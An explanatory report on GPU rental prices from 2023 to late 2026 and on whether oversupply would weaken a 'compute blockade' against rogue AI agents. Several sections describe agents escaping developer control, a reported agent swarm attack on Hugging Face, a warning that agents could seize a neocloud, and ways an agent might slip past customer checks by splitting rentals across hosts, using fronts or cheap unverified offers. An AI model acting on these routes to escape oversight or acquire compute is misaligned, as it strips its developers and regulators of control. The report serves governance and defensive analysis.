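# GPU rental prices, oversupply and the denial of compute to rogue AI agents

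## How GPU rental works and what a compute blockade would have to stop

GPU rental businesses rent out computer chips by the hour, month or year to people who want to train or run AI models. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that does a great many simple calculations at the same time. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images on screens, but AI models need much the same arithmetic. A large model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and each word of its output requires multiplications with many or all of them. An ordinary processor can do this too, but far too slowly to be very useful.

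Nvidia's H100 was the main data-centre chip for AI in 2023 and 2024, and it remains the usual yardstick for rental prices. It has 80 gigabytes of memory and is normally installed in a server of eight, called a node. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which is too much for one H100 but fits easily on part of a node. The H200 is the H100's successor with more memory, and Blackwell (the B200 and B300) is the next generation. Rental prices are per GPU-hour, the use of one GPU for one hour, so renting a full node for a day uses 192 GPU-hours.

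Buying and installing one H100 cost $50,000 or more in 2024, before electricity and cooling, according to *$2 H100s* by Cheah, who co-founded Featherless AI, a company that itself rents GPUs. At $2 per GPU-hour, that sum would rent one for 25,000 hours, or nearly three years around the clock. The website IntuitionLabs estimates that buying breaks even sooner, after 18 to 24 months of continuous heavy use, which is consistent with Cheah's figure only if renting costs roughly $3 to $4 an hour. Few users keep a chip busy day and night for even 18 months. People rent if they need a node for a weekend or cannot predict next year's needs.

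### From Nvidia to the user

A host is any business or person that rents out GPUs. The biggest hosts are the hyperscalers, the largest general cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which offer many products besides GPU rental. A neocloud, such as CoreWeave or Nebius, is a cloud company whose main business is renting out GPUs. Liquid Compute, a New York startup building an exchange for computing capacity, says it tracks over 200 neoclouds, many with operations in the Asia-Pacific region, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*.

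A small host owns anywhere from a single machine to a few dozen servers and usually has no sales staff. The natural place for it to rent out its GPUs is a marketplace such as Vast.ai, which lists GPUs from many hosts and handles payment. Cheah described the typical owner of an underused cluster as holding 8 to 64 nodes, or 64 to 512 GPUs at eight per node. According to its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the research firm SemiAnalysis also collects prices from routers and aggregators, which gather offers from several hosts.

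Nvidia and its hardware partners sell the H100 to an owner as part of a server. Some owners pay cash, but Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that others need Nvidia's financial backing to buy the equipment. The owner installs the server in a data centre, which may belong to another company, and looks for a tenant. In 2023 that tenant was often an AI startup that had committed to three to five years to get any chips at all. When the startup finished training its model, or gave up on training one, it listed the GPU-hours it had paid for but no longer needed on a resale site. An inference provider, a company that runs models and sells their output, might buy them there and serve the public. Four or five businesses then stand between Nvidia and the end user, although a hyperscaler can do everything after the purchase itself.

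The length of this chain matters because only the business that opens the user's account or signs the user's contract has a direct opportunity to learn who the user is. Businesses further up the chain see only their own customer, who may be a middleman.

| How the user gets the GPU | Who deals with the user | What the GPU's owner can see |
|---|---|---|
| From a hyperscaler or neocloud that owns it | The owner | The user's own account or contract |
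| Through a marketplace | The marketplace | A job on the machine, plus whatever the marketplace passes on |
| As a subtenant of another renter | The first renter | The first renter |
| As a customer of an inference provider | The inference provider | The inference provider |

An inference provider mostly sells the use of models it has chosen. An AI system would need one of the other kinds of GPU rental to run a copy of itself, because those give the renter a machine and let the renter decide what to load on it.

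Middlemen appear in the GPU rental market during shortages as well as when GPUs are plentiful. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, from April 2026, when hosts had almost nothing left to rent out, describes renters who divided up their clusters and sublet the pieces. It also describes large deals in which a hyperscaler rents from a neocloud and resells the capacity to an AI laboratory. The neocloud's tenant on paper is then not the actual user, although in a deal of that size everyone presumably knows which laboratory it is. In November 2026, as the market softened, AI companies were again hurrying to pass on capacity they had leased, according to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, a Taiwanese report that relays the technology outlet The Information.

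Nvidia has recently begun to care who rents its GPUs. It has told its cloud partners that at least 51% of their services must go to non-Chinese firms, according to Financial Times reporting relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. It also requires tracking from Southeast Asian hosts that want to become official partners. Nvidia has neither confirmed nor denied the quota, which it reportedly passed on by word of mouth. To meet such a quota, a host would probably need to know at least which country its customers come from.

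### On-demand, spot and contract

On-demand rental means renting by the hour at a posted price with no commitment. It suits developers trying something out, researchers with a short run, and small companies whose load varies. The host sets a price and rarely changes it, so utilisation, the share of the host's GPU-hours that are rented, varies more from day to day. The host eventually cuts the price if too many GPUs stand idle, and raises it if all of them are busy. One host's on-demand price therefore stays flat for long stretches and then jumps, which is why SemiAnalysis regards utilisation as the better day-to-day sign of demand for on-demand rentals.

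In spot rental, a host rents out spare capacity for short periods, often on terms that let it take the GPU back. This suits jobs that can stop and resume without harm, such as processing a large batch of documents overnight. Spot capacity can be expensive. During the shortage of early 2026, customers competed to pay $14 per GPU-hour for B200s at Amazon. Some price indexes use "spot" more broadly, to mean all short-term rental.

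Under a contract, host and renter negotiate a price per GPU-hour for a fixed term. One-year contracts attract companies other than AI laboratories, along with overflow demand from very large buyers. Smaller laboratories and companies built around AI tend to sign for one to three years. The big laboratories dominate the four- and five-year deals and take 50 or 100 megawatts at a time, enough for about 24,000 or 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Neoclouds like these long deals because they can borrow against them. Lenders worry less about future GPU prices when a renter has committed to five years of rent.

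According to SemiAnalysis, most GPU rental by value happens under contract, and posted prices cover only the short-term remainder. SemiAnalysis sells contract-price data and arranges some transactions itself, so it has a reason to emphasize contracts, but NOWnews also describes a market made up mainly of private long-term agreements. Posted prices are therefore a poor guide for investors, though they may be more useful than contract prices for assessing rogue AI. A five-year lease of 24,000 chips involves scrutiny from lawyers and lenders, whereas an unknown customer who wants a few GPUs today would rent them short-term.

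### Rogue AI agents and the compute blockade

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions on a computer to pursue a goal, rather than only answering questions. A rogue AI agent is one that runs outside the control of any developer or lawful operator and obtains its own resources.

The policy institute RAND built an exercise around the idea and published it in October 2025 as *Infinite Potential*. Participants played the senior members of the US National Security Council and had to advise the President on a global cyberattack. About a week into the game, they learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents spreading through the world's digital infrastructure with no known motive.

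That was fiction, and real events have not yet gone that far. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes breaking in (an AI system gets into somebody else's computers), breaking out (it gets past the limits its developer set), full escape, and insider infiltration. He writes that breaking in and breaking out have both happened, and his running example is the 2026 attack by a swarm of agents on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. He considers full escape and infiltration still hypothetical. Only full escape would create a customer for GPU hosts, since an agent that has left its developer's machines needs other machines to run on.

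A compute blockade is a coordinated refusal by hosts to rent GPUs to rogue AI agents or to those who act for them, such as a front company or a person paid to open an account. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, points out that a provider can restrict or shut off rented computing at any stage, which the seller of a physical chip cannot do. The idea of a blockade draws on this difference. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), to which GovAI staff also contributed, assigns computing providers four roles in regulation: securing systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules. Those proposals were meant for companies and foreign states, whereas a blockade would apply the same controls to customers that are themselves software.

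The closest existing thing to a compute blockade is the American attempt to keep advanced chips from Chinese firms. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, argued in May that if Washington stays on that course it will eventually have to restrict cloud access as well as sales. By late November the US government had announced a coming clampdown on data centres that give Chinese firms remote use of chips they are barred from buying, The Business Times reports. A blockade against rogue agents would be harder to enforce. Tencent has a registered office and published accounts, so a host knows whom to refuse, whereas a rogue agent would use whatever name it had managed to obtain.

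So hosts would first have to recognise the renter. Most proposals rely on know-your-customer (KYC) checks, in which the host establishes who is renting and for what purpose. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would require large providers to verify any customer who uses more than a set amount of computing and to turn away those they cannot verify. Its thresholds are meant to catch the training of the most advanced models, so an agent that rented a single node to run one copy of itself would presumably fall far below them.

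Recognizing a rogue agent keeps it off a host's GPUs only if the host then refuses to rent to it or ends its existing rental. The host gives up the rent by doing so, and how much money it loses depends on whether another customer is waiting for the same GPUs.

A blockade also has to include every large host, because a single one left outside could give an agent thousands of GPUs, compared with a few from a small host. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that a customer refused by one provider can split its work among several others or move to another country, and that each provider's records cover only its own business. Ten hosts might each see a small and unremarkable account. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) raises a more basic problem, which is that authorities can inspect or shut down AI hardware only if they know where it is. Likewise,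 hosts can be asked to join a blockade only if its organizers know they exist.

Even a complete blockade would only stop rogue agents from renting GPUs, and they could still try to steal access. In September 2026 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, warned that the next agents to go rogue would try to take over a neocloud and run more copies of themselves there, as Asianet Newsable's *NBIS, IREN, CRWV At Risk?* reports. Better security at the neoclouds, which Sutskever asked for, would help prevent such a takeover.

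### Two claims about oversupply

Oversupply, when hosts have rentable GPUs that sit idle at the going price, comes and goes. The price of renting an H100 fell from the 2023 shortage to a low in October 2025, then rose. By October 2026 it was 35% above its January level, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Signs of oversupply returned in November 2026, although the price falls that NOWnews and The Business Times reported were for Blackwell chips.

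It is tempting to connect this cycle to the danger from rogue agents, and there are two claims one can make.

- **Weaker checks:** oversupply makes hosts check their customers less. An idle GPU earns nothing, so a host with many of them loses money on every check that delays a customer or drives one away.
- **Harder enforcement:** oversupply makes a compute blockade harder to enforce. Idle GPUs at many hosts mean more doors to knock on, lower prices once inside, and more owners with a reason to break ranks.

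Either claim could be true without the other. Even if no host relaxed its checks, a rogue agent could get around a blockade by renting from a few hosts that had never checked anyone. Hosts might also relax their checks in general but still honour an urgent request to refuse one particular renter.

Both claims can be tested against the GPU shortage in the first half of 2026. When SemiAnalysis tried to rent 64 H100s or H200s that spring, half the providers it asked had sold out. If oversupply loosens checks, sold-out hosts should have been choosier about their customers. And if idle GPUs would undermine a blockade, a rogue agent should have struggled to rent even the few it needed to keep running.

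## How H100 rental prices fell from 2023 to October 2025

GPU hosts do not usually disclose how many of their GPUs are idle, so claims about shortage or oversupply are mostly based on rental prices. Several firms publish hourly H100 rental prices, but their figures differ. The H100 index of Silicon Data, a market-data startup, averaged $2.36 in June 2025, according to AI CERTs, while SemiAnalysis put its own H100 index at $3.34 for the same quarter. These figures can both be right because the two firms collect different prices and combine them differently.

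### How the price indexes work

The simplest method is to take the median of the prices hosts advertise. One absurd listing barely moves a median. GPU Markets' *Methodology*, from an anonymous website, describes an index that does this daily at 00:30 UTC, and the research site AIMultiple publishes monthly medians of listed prices. But a listed price is only an offer. AIMultiple leaves out negotiated contracts and cautions that listings differ in stock status, so some of its prices may be for GPUs that nobody can currently rent.

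CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026), a draft methodology, describes a more elaborate version. It covers on-demand prices at neoclouds and marketplaces such as RunPod, Vast.ai and Lambda, and excludes hyperscalers. Each hour, the index averages all listed prices with equal weight, but caps each provider at 25% of the total weight. If 40 of 100 listings come from Vast.ai and no other provider exceeds the cap, each Vast.ai listing gets a weight of 0.625 and every other listing gets 1.25, which reduces Vast.ai's share to 25%.

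The draft's rules for excluding bad data can also exclude real low prices. The index drops a provider if its average price moves by more than 33% from its last accepted value, or is more than 60% away from the median provider's. The provider returns only when its average is within 30% of the median. With a median of $2.50, the index would drop a host that charged less than $1.00 and would not take it back until it charged at least $1.75. This is sensible for a financial benchmark, since many such prices are presumably mistakes, but the index could not distinguish them from the prices of a host selling off idle GPU time. It also ignores marketplace machines that the marketplace has not verified. An index of this kind is therefore most likely to miss the cheapest and least reputable offers, which might well interest a rogue AI agent.

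Silicon Data publishes what it calls a spot price. It launched its index in May 2025 and described it as the first daily benchmark for GPU rental (Silicon Data, 2025). *A Price Index Could Clarify Opaque GPU Rental Costs for AI* reports that the company processes 3.5 million data points a day from more than 30 sources to calculate an average. Only some of these data points concern the H100, since AI CERTs reports that they cover about 50 kinds of chip.

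Silicon Data also has to make different H100 rentals comparable, which is hard. The Next Web's *AI compute becomes a tradable commodity on 5 October* explains that two clusters of identical chips can deliver different amounts of work, depending on how the owner has connected and configured them. Hosts charge for these differences. In Cheah's example, Voltage Park asked more for H100s linked by InfiniBand, a fast network useful for training, than for H100s on ordinary Ethernet. Unless an index corrects for this, it can fall just because more H100s with Ethernet are on offer.

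A transaction index avoids some of these problems by recording what renters actually paid. Ornn has published one on the Bloomberg Terminal since April 2026, and it reflects negotiated deals between data centres and buyers, according to GPU Markets (2026). But in May 2026 somebody posted a Bloomberg chart in which Ornn's H100 index differed starkly from Silicon Data's, according to *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, another anonymous page.

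Contract prices are seldom public, so SemiAnalysis polls more than 100 neoclouds, buyers and sellers every month. It publishes the range of the middle half of the answers, from the 25th to the 75th percentile. It checks the answers against actual transactions, including a few it arranged itself. Outsiders still have to trust its choice of whom to ask, and hosts have some reason to report flattering prices.

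For its H100 index, SemiAnalysis collects prices from hyperscalers, neoclouds, marketplaces and resellers. It counts at most one price from each provider every hour and gives hyperscalers more weight than the rest, then combines these prices with the results of its contract survey. It favours sources whose prices move with the market over fixed list prices.

The weight on hyperscalers matters a great deal because they charge several times as much as anyone else for the same chip, so an H100 can appear to cost $3 or $10 an hour depending on which prices one picks. *RLBoost* (2025), a paper on training models with interruptible GPUs, averaged prices across regions and found that a machine with eight H100s cost $65.96 an hour at Amazon and $101.62 at Google, or $8.25 and $12.70 per GPU. As spot capacity, the same machines cost $2.53 and $2.97 per GPU. The gap remained a year later. *AquiLLM*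 (2026) found specialist clouds listing H100s at about $2 to $3.50 in September 2026 and hyperscalers at about $7 to $11, and *Spotlight* (2026) calculated averages of $10.08 on demand and $2.87 spot for three hyperscalers that June.

Prices vary a lot even within one marketplace. *Deadline-Aware Online Scheduling for LLM Fine-Tuning with Spot Market Predictions* (2025) recorded prices for the A100, the H100's predecessor, on Vast.ai every half hour for ten days. The median was about 60% of the 90th-percentile price. A renter who shops around pays much less than one who takes the first available offer.

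An index of on-demand prices also reacts late because hosts rarely change their prices. If a host charges $2.99 per GPU-hour and its utilisation falls from 90% to 60%, its income per GPU falls from $2.69 to $1.79 an hour, but the index still records $2.99 until the host cuts its price. SemiAnalysis adds that posted prices often change only after contract prices have moved.

Hosts also copy one another's prices. *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025), a SemiAnalysis guide to GPU clouds from March 2025, reports that Lambda typically sets the on-demand rate. Most others follow when Lambda changes its price, so one company's decision can cause a jump in on-demand prices. Not every host follows closely, however. The guide calls Lambda's $2.99 the best on-demand price then available, but mentions elsewhere that Nebius was renting out H100s for half as much.

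### The SemiAnalysis series

SemiAnalysis has figures for the whole period of the fall, in dollars per GPU-hour.

| Period | H100 index | On-demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | – | – | 2.70–3.40 |
| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | – | 2.65–3.30 |
| Q1 2024 | 5.78 | – | 2.50–3.10 |
| Q2 2024 | 4.77 | 3.90 | 2.20–2.50 |
| Q3 2024 | 4.44 | 3.45 | 2.15–2.45 |
| Q4 2024 | 3.91 | 2.85–3.15 | 1.90–2.10 |
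| Q1 2025 | 3.60 | 2.70–3.00 | 1.80–2.10 |
| Q2 2025 | 3.34 | 2.50–3.00 | 1.80–2.10 |
| July 2025 | 2.79 | 2.25–3.00 | 1.70–2.00 |
| August 2025 | 2.90 | 2.00–3.00 | 1.50–2.00 |
| September 2025 | 2.90 | 2.00–3.00 | 1.50–2.00 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–1.95 |

The contract prices assume that the renter pays 25% in advance. The middle of the October 2025 contract range is $1.70, which SemiAnalysis also quotes in its April 2026 article as the low for one-year contracts. People sometimes call the index a spot price because SemiAnalysis used to publish the same values as its "Spot Selected Index". SemiAnalysis now calls it a composite, which is a better name because the index combines hyperscaler, neocloud and survey prices.

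From the second half of 2023 to October 2025, the index fell by 57%. The midpoint price of one-year contracts fell by 44%, from $3.05 in the first half of 2023 to $1.70. The index started at more than twice the contract price and ended at about 1.7 times that price. Much of the index's fall was in the premium for getting an H100 at short notice, which customers who could commit for a year had never paid.

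Only one-year contract prices for H100s hit their low in October 2025. The index had already fallen to $2.79 in July and stayed slightly above that afterwards, and the low end of the on-demand range reached its minimum in August and September. The later recovery was also first of all a recovery in one-year contract prices.

The index fell from $3.34 in the second quarter of 2025 to $2.79 in July, which is odd because contract prices barely moved at the time. The index weights hyperscalers heavily, so the most natural explanation is a price cut by one of them. Amazon is the most likely candidate, since it charged about a third less than Google for eight H100s by the autumn, according to RLBoost.

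### From $8 to $2

The popular account that H100 rental prices fell from $8 an hour to $2 comes from Cheah's article of 11 October 2024. By his account, H100s first rented for about $4.70 an hour and then for over $8 during 2023, when founders were desperate to train a model that would convince investors to fund the next round. At the start of 2024, several providers were charging about $2.85. By August, bidders at auction could rent a few H100s for days or weeks at $1 to $2 an hour.

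SemiAnalysis's figures for about the same stretch of time give a much smaller fall.

| What is compared | 2023 | Late 2024 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheah's headline prices | $8 | $2 | 75% |
| SemiAnalysis index | $6.62 | $3.91 | 41% |
| One-year contracts, midpoint | $2.98 | $2.00 | 33% |

Hardly any single customer would have seen the price fall 75%, from $8 to $2. The most desperate customers paid $8 at the worst moment of the shortage, while the $2 price was for a patient customer renting capacity that someone else had left unused. A company that signed one-year contracts would have paid about $3 in late 2023, when others were bidding $8, and about $2 one year later.

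Although some H100s had fallen to $2, Cheah expected large clusters with InfiniBand to keep renting for $2.90 or more, because customers who needed one had no alternative. His $2 headline price best fits small, short rentals, so it may be a better guide than the contract price to what a rogue agent would pay, though the earlier $8 price was the peak.

The choice of price does not explain one disagreement between Cheah and SemiAnalysis. Cheah writes that hosts in 2023 pushed customers into three-to-five-year commitments at more than $4 an hour, typically with at least half paid up front. SemiAnalysis puts one-year contracts at $2.65 to $3.30 in the second half of that year, and customers would normally expect a discount for committing longer. Cheah may have had in mind startups that paid extra to get GPUs sooner. They could have paid well above the 75th percentile, where SemiAnalysis's published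 range stops.

### Why prices fell

Cheah wrote that many H100 shipments had run six months late or more in 2023 and that these chips were now arriving, along with the newer H200s. Patel and colleagues attribute the fall in 2024 to Nvidia making more H100s, though they confirm that late delivery was widespread among GPU clouds. In both accounts, more chips reached the market, but a backlog arriving together should cause one sharp drop. The midpoint of one-year contract prices fell by 16% in the second quarter of 2024, by 2% in the third and by 13% in the fourth. Late deliveries could explain the second-quarter drop, but probably not the fourth-quarter one as well.

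The number of hosts was also growing. By March 2025 Patel and colleagues counted more than 100 and called GPU rental a buyers' market. TrendForce's *Why GPU Rental Prices Keep Falling*, which relays the Financial Times, argues that newcomers struggled to find customers because most of the AI startups and research institutions that want GPUs were already with a hyperscaler. Ordinary businesses that want a chatbot pay OpenAI or Anthropic to use a model and never rent a GPU. So the newcomers competed on price. Some small hosts were renting out A100s for $0.40 an hour while hyperscalers charged over $4.

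TrendForce also relays the claim that hyperscalers kept their rates largely unchanged, which may not be true of Amazon. TrendForce's hardware prices appear to be for eight-GPU servers, not single chips, so its break-even calculations are unreliable. The point about newcomers does not depend on those calculations, and it is a reason to be careful with averages, which can fall without any host cutting its price if enough cheaper hosts enter the market.

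Some of the supply came from startups that had reserved H100s on multi-year contracts and resold the time they no longer needed. *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) lists brokers and marketplaces as one of the four main kinds of business in GPU rental. It also describes venture capital firms that set up clusters for the startups they invest in, offering 512 or 1,000 GPUs for short periods at well below neocloud prices in exchange for equity. Working out how far resale pushed prices down would require a count of resold GPU-hours. Resale seems a good explanation for the auction prices of $1 to $2, since the sellers had already spent the money, but it is less clear that it lowered one-year contract prices by much.

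Cheah's third explanation is that companies stopped training their own models. Once there were good open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, most companies found it cheaper to fine-tune one by training it a little further on their own data. Cheah writes that training even a model with 7 billion weights from scratch takes at least 16 nodes, while fine-tuning usually takes one and rarely more than four. A company that switched might go from 128 H100s to eight. He estimated that fewer than 50 teams in the world were in the market for 16 nodes at any one time, and that there were more than 50 clusters of that size.

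These estimates are Cheah's alone, and his company makes its money from open-weight models, so he had a reason to think they were taking over. A bigger problem is that open-weight models also create demand for GPUs, as Cheah acknowledged, because somebody has to run them. When DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, launched its open-weight model in early 2025, H200 rents briefly stopped falling and even rose, according to Patel and colleagues, and one-year H100 contract prices held steady for two quarters. SemiAnalysis later named open models as one of the causes of the 2026 shortage. Open-weight models could have pushed rents down in 2024 and up in 2026, depending on whether the training they replaced used more GPU-hours than running them added. Cheah may well be right that it did in 2024, but little besides his own account confirms it.

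A company that only wanted to run models did not necessarily need an H100. Nvidia recommended its L40S for this work. By Cheah's figures, the L40S had a third of the H100's performance at a fifth of the price, or about 1.7 times as much computing per dollar, as long as the model was small enough not to need many chips working together. AMD and Intel also sold alternatives, and Cheah reports that GPUs once used for cryptocurrency mining were entering the cloud market in large numbers. These chips gave customers other options without adding to the supply of H100s.

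Cheah's fourth explanation was that the largest developers, such as Facebook, xAI and arguably OpenAI, were leaving public clouds to build their own clusters. Other evidence contradicts this explanation more directly than his others. Patel and Nishball reported that same month that Microsoft was spending about $200 million a month on GPUs rented from neoclouds, despite having its own data centres. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, that would pay for about 110,000 H100s running day and night. In March 2025, Patel and colleagues listed OpenAI and Meta, Facebook's parent company, among CoreWeave's customers.

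Still, Cheah's claim has some merit for smaller clusters. He noted that clusters of about 1,000 nodes had become too small for the leading developers. Patel and colleagues found that CoreWeave was the only neocloud able to run more than 10,000 H100s reliably, and that it seldom accepted short rentals. So the big developers kept renting, but from a few very large hosts. A neocloud with 50 nodes could not win their business and had to compete for other customers.

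Patel and colleagues put more emphasis on the next generation of chips. They write that H100 prices kept falling in late 2024 because buyers had turned their attention to Blackwell, which few of them could yet rent. A customer who signs a one-year H100 contract in December will still be paying for it the following autumn, when a competitor may be using something much better, so the customer asks for a discount or a shorter term. According to the guide, most customers no longer signed contracts of one to three years by March 2025.

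The guide also calculates how far Blackwell could lower the H100's rental price. Renters care about the cost of a given amount of work, so they should be willing to pay 2.2 times as much per hour for a chip that does 2.2 times as much work. Patel and colleagues assume that a GB200, a Blackwell chip sold in racks of 72, rents for $2.20 an hour, and conclude that an H100 would have to rent for $0.98 to compete. They call this a 65% discount, but it is about 55%, which matches their estimate of the GB200's advantage in training. They put its advantage in running models at 75%, which would mean an even lower H100 price. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the same month that once Blackwell shipped in volume, "you couldn't even give Hoppers away". Hopper is the chip generation that includes the H100 and H200.

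The calculation assumes that anyone who would prefer a GB200 can get one. If Blackwell chips are scarce, they don't determine H100 rents, and people keep renting H100s at whatever an hour of computing is worth to them. SemiAnalysis, which published the guide, later recalled that most of the industry expected H100 rents to fall considerably as Blackwell arrived. The price of one-year contracts fell to about $1.70 an hour in October 2025, still far above $0.98, and then began to rise.

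## Why prices rose in 2026 and began to slip in November

According to SemiAnalysis, the price of a one-year H100 contract had passed $2 an hour by late January 2026 and reached $2.35 in March, 38% above the October low. SemiAnalysis expected the price to rise another 15 to 20% by the end of March. That rise seems to have taken a little longer, since Measured AI's newsletter article *Neoclouds* puts the price at about $2.65 in May, 13% more than in March.

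SemiAnalysis's composite H100 index did not show this rise. It was $2.84 in October and $2.82 in SemiAnalysis's price table for March. One reason is probably that on-demand prices move slowly. But the composite also includes contract prices, so either those have very little weight in it or some other prices fell over the winter.

Silicon Data's H100 price rose from just under $2 at the start of the year to nearly $3 by early August, according to *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. The 35% rise from January to late October that Asianet Newsable reports comes from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and is based on Ornn's data. Another investment firm, Social Capital, put the rise since December at 45%, according to IBTimes UK's *'Freefall': Ken Griffin's GPU Warning Gets Blunt Backing From Michael Burry*.

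EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two prices for mid-October. An index of completed neocloud rentals stood at $2.74 on 16 October, while the median of 36 advertised on-demand prices from 34 providers was $3.53. EconoTimes warns against comparing them directly, because they use different data and cover different periods. Still, a gap of this kind is unsurprising, because the transaction index gives more weight to high-volume rentals and large customers can usually negotiate a discount.

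| Date | What the price covers | H100 price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | One-year contracts (SemiAnalysis) | $1.70 |
| October 2025 | Composite index (SemiAnalysis) | $2.84 |
| March 2026 | One-year contracts (SemiAnalysis) | $2.35 |
| March 2026 | Composite index (SemiAnalysis) | $2.82 |
| May 2026 | One-year contracts (Measured AI, citing SemiAnalysis) | about $2.65 |
| Early August 2026 | Silicon Data | nearly $3 |
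| 16 October 2026 | Completed neocloud rentals (EconoTimes) | $2.74 |
| 12–18 October 2026 | Median advertised on-demand price (EconoTimes) | $3.53 |

Rental prices rose much faster for newer chips than for the H100. According to Andreessen Horowitz, H200 rents had risen 160% since January and B200 rents 120%. Renters were presumably paying for the H200's larger memory, since a large open-weight model fits on fewer H200s than H100s.

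Some sellers even claimed that H100s now cost more to rent than when they were new. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents out GPUs on a huge scale, said so on an earnings call in October, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, NVDA Jump Overnight*, and so did Chase Lochmiller, chief executive of the data-centre company Crusoe, according to 고's *AI 컴퓨팅 가격 예상보다 더 오른다*. Published prices do not support the claim. The one-year contract price in May 2026 had only returned to the bottom of the 2023 range, and short-term rentals in 2023 cost far more. The claim may be true of some long contracts for large clusters. In the spring, SemiAnalysis heard of H100 contracts that customers had renewed at the same price they agreed two or three years earlier.

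### How hard it was to find a GPU

For much of early 2026, finding any GPU to rent was a bigger problem than the price. SemiAnalysis reported in April that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU it followed, and that customers with on-demand machines would not give them up even after prices rose. Some of the largest neoclouds had stopped renting out single nodes. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

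SemiAnalysis helps AI laboratories find GPUs for rent, so it would see a lot of frustrated buyers. For *ShuntServe*, a paper on running models with interruptible GPUs, Jeong, Song and colleagues (2026) independently tracked which GPUs Amazon had available as spot capacity in its Oregon region, hour by hour from 13 to 18 March 2026. H100s were available 28.64% of the time, or about 41 hours out of 144. They could not get a B200 at any point in the six days.

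This covers one region of one host for less than a week. Spot capacity also disappears first in a shortage, so anyone willing to pay the on-demand price could probably get an H100 somewhat more easily than 28.64% suggests, though not much more easily, according to SemiAnalysis.

Jeong and colleagues also found that cheaper chips, such as Nvidia's L4, A10G and L40S, were often available when the better ones were not. Their system combines these chips to run a model with 70 billion weights, which would otherwise need two H100s. So even with no H100s for rent, someone in March 2026 could have run a fairly capable model on cheaper chips, though it would have taken more engineering work.

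### What caused the shortage

Demand for H100s was already holding up in late 2025, when most of the industry expected it to collapse. SemiAnalysis attributes this first to the spread of open-weight models, which companies rent GPUs to run. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code then increased demand. One user may run several agents at once, each calling the model repeatedly during a task. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $30 billion in early April. Image and video generators also increased demand, and newly funded AI laboratories wanted their own GPUs.

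The large laboratories were so short of GPUs that they also rented them on shorter contracts, competing with everyone else. Old chips were in demand too, because new ones were not better value for every job. SemiAnalysis writes that the latest Blackwell systems are best for running very large models, while H100s can still be the best value for training.

The second cause was the rising price of memory chips. In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common types of memory were about four and five times what they had been a year earlier. Server makers responded by raising AI server prices by more than their own costs had risen. Some hosts then delayed or cancelled purchases because the expected rent no longer justified the price. Liu reports in *Why GPU Server Prices Are Unpredictable*, an article in The Information, that many cloud providers also raised their prices for AI developers.

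Higher memory prices do not raise costs for a host that installed its H100s in 2023. They let it charge more only by making its competitors' new servers more expensive or keeping them from arriving. That effect is delayed, because a server that a host decides not to order in January would not have been running until months later. One-year H100 contracts had already risen from $1.70 to $2 by late January, so demand seems to better explain the start of the rise. Memory prices do more to help explain why new supply did not end the shortage in the spring.

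Existing customers also kept old GPUs off the market. Many H100s rented in 2023 and 2024 would normally have become available as their contracts ended, but the AI laboratories renewed, in some cases through 2028. Most hosts told SemiAnalysis that they had no H100s or H200s coming off contract. Few GPUs changed hands except through subletting, so a handful of determined buyers could push up the price of the GPUs that were available.

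The shortage then reinforced itself to some extent. Hosts that saw rents rising bought servers before they became even more expensive, which raised server prices further. Hosts could also choose among customers, so they asked for longer contracts and more money up front, although only months earlier they had been undercutting one another to keep their GPUs busy.

Chamath Palihapitiya, Social Capital's founder, blames a shortage of electricity. A host cannot rent out GPUs it has no power to run. The shortage does limit new data centres and could explain why prices stayed high, but it built up over years, so it poorly explains the sudden jump in rents between October and March.

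### Did tighter lending raise rents?

Hosts buy most of their GPUs with borrowed money, so less lending could mean fewer GPUs and higher rents. The claim that this happened in 2026 is hard to trace to an original source. The blog post *Why Blackwell Didn’t Ease the H100 Market* mentions tighter financing alongside the tight H100 market, but it comes from a company that lends to GPU owners and benefits when those owners think money is scarce.

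ServerNews' *Лучше синица в руке*, a Russian report relaying the trade publication Datacenter Knowledge, says that in April 2026 data-centre owners were turning away neoclouds whose finances they did not trust. One owner refused a neocloud that offered to sign for 15 years at up to $160 per kilowatt, above the usual $140 to $155, and to pay the first six months in advance. The neocloud wanted 2 megawatts at once and up to 12 within 18 months. By SemiAnalysis's ratio, 12 megawatts would be enough for nearly 6,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

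But empty data-centre space was at a record low in North America, so the owner could presumably rent those 12 megawatts to another company, which would also fill them with GPUs. Refusals like this one determine which companies become hosts, but they reduce the number of GPUs only while the space stands empty. ServerNews reports that deals could stall for months because data-centre owners would not build without a signed tenant, and neoclouds would not sign without GPUs and customers of their own.

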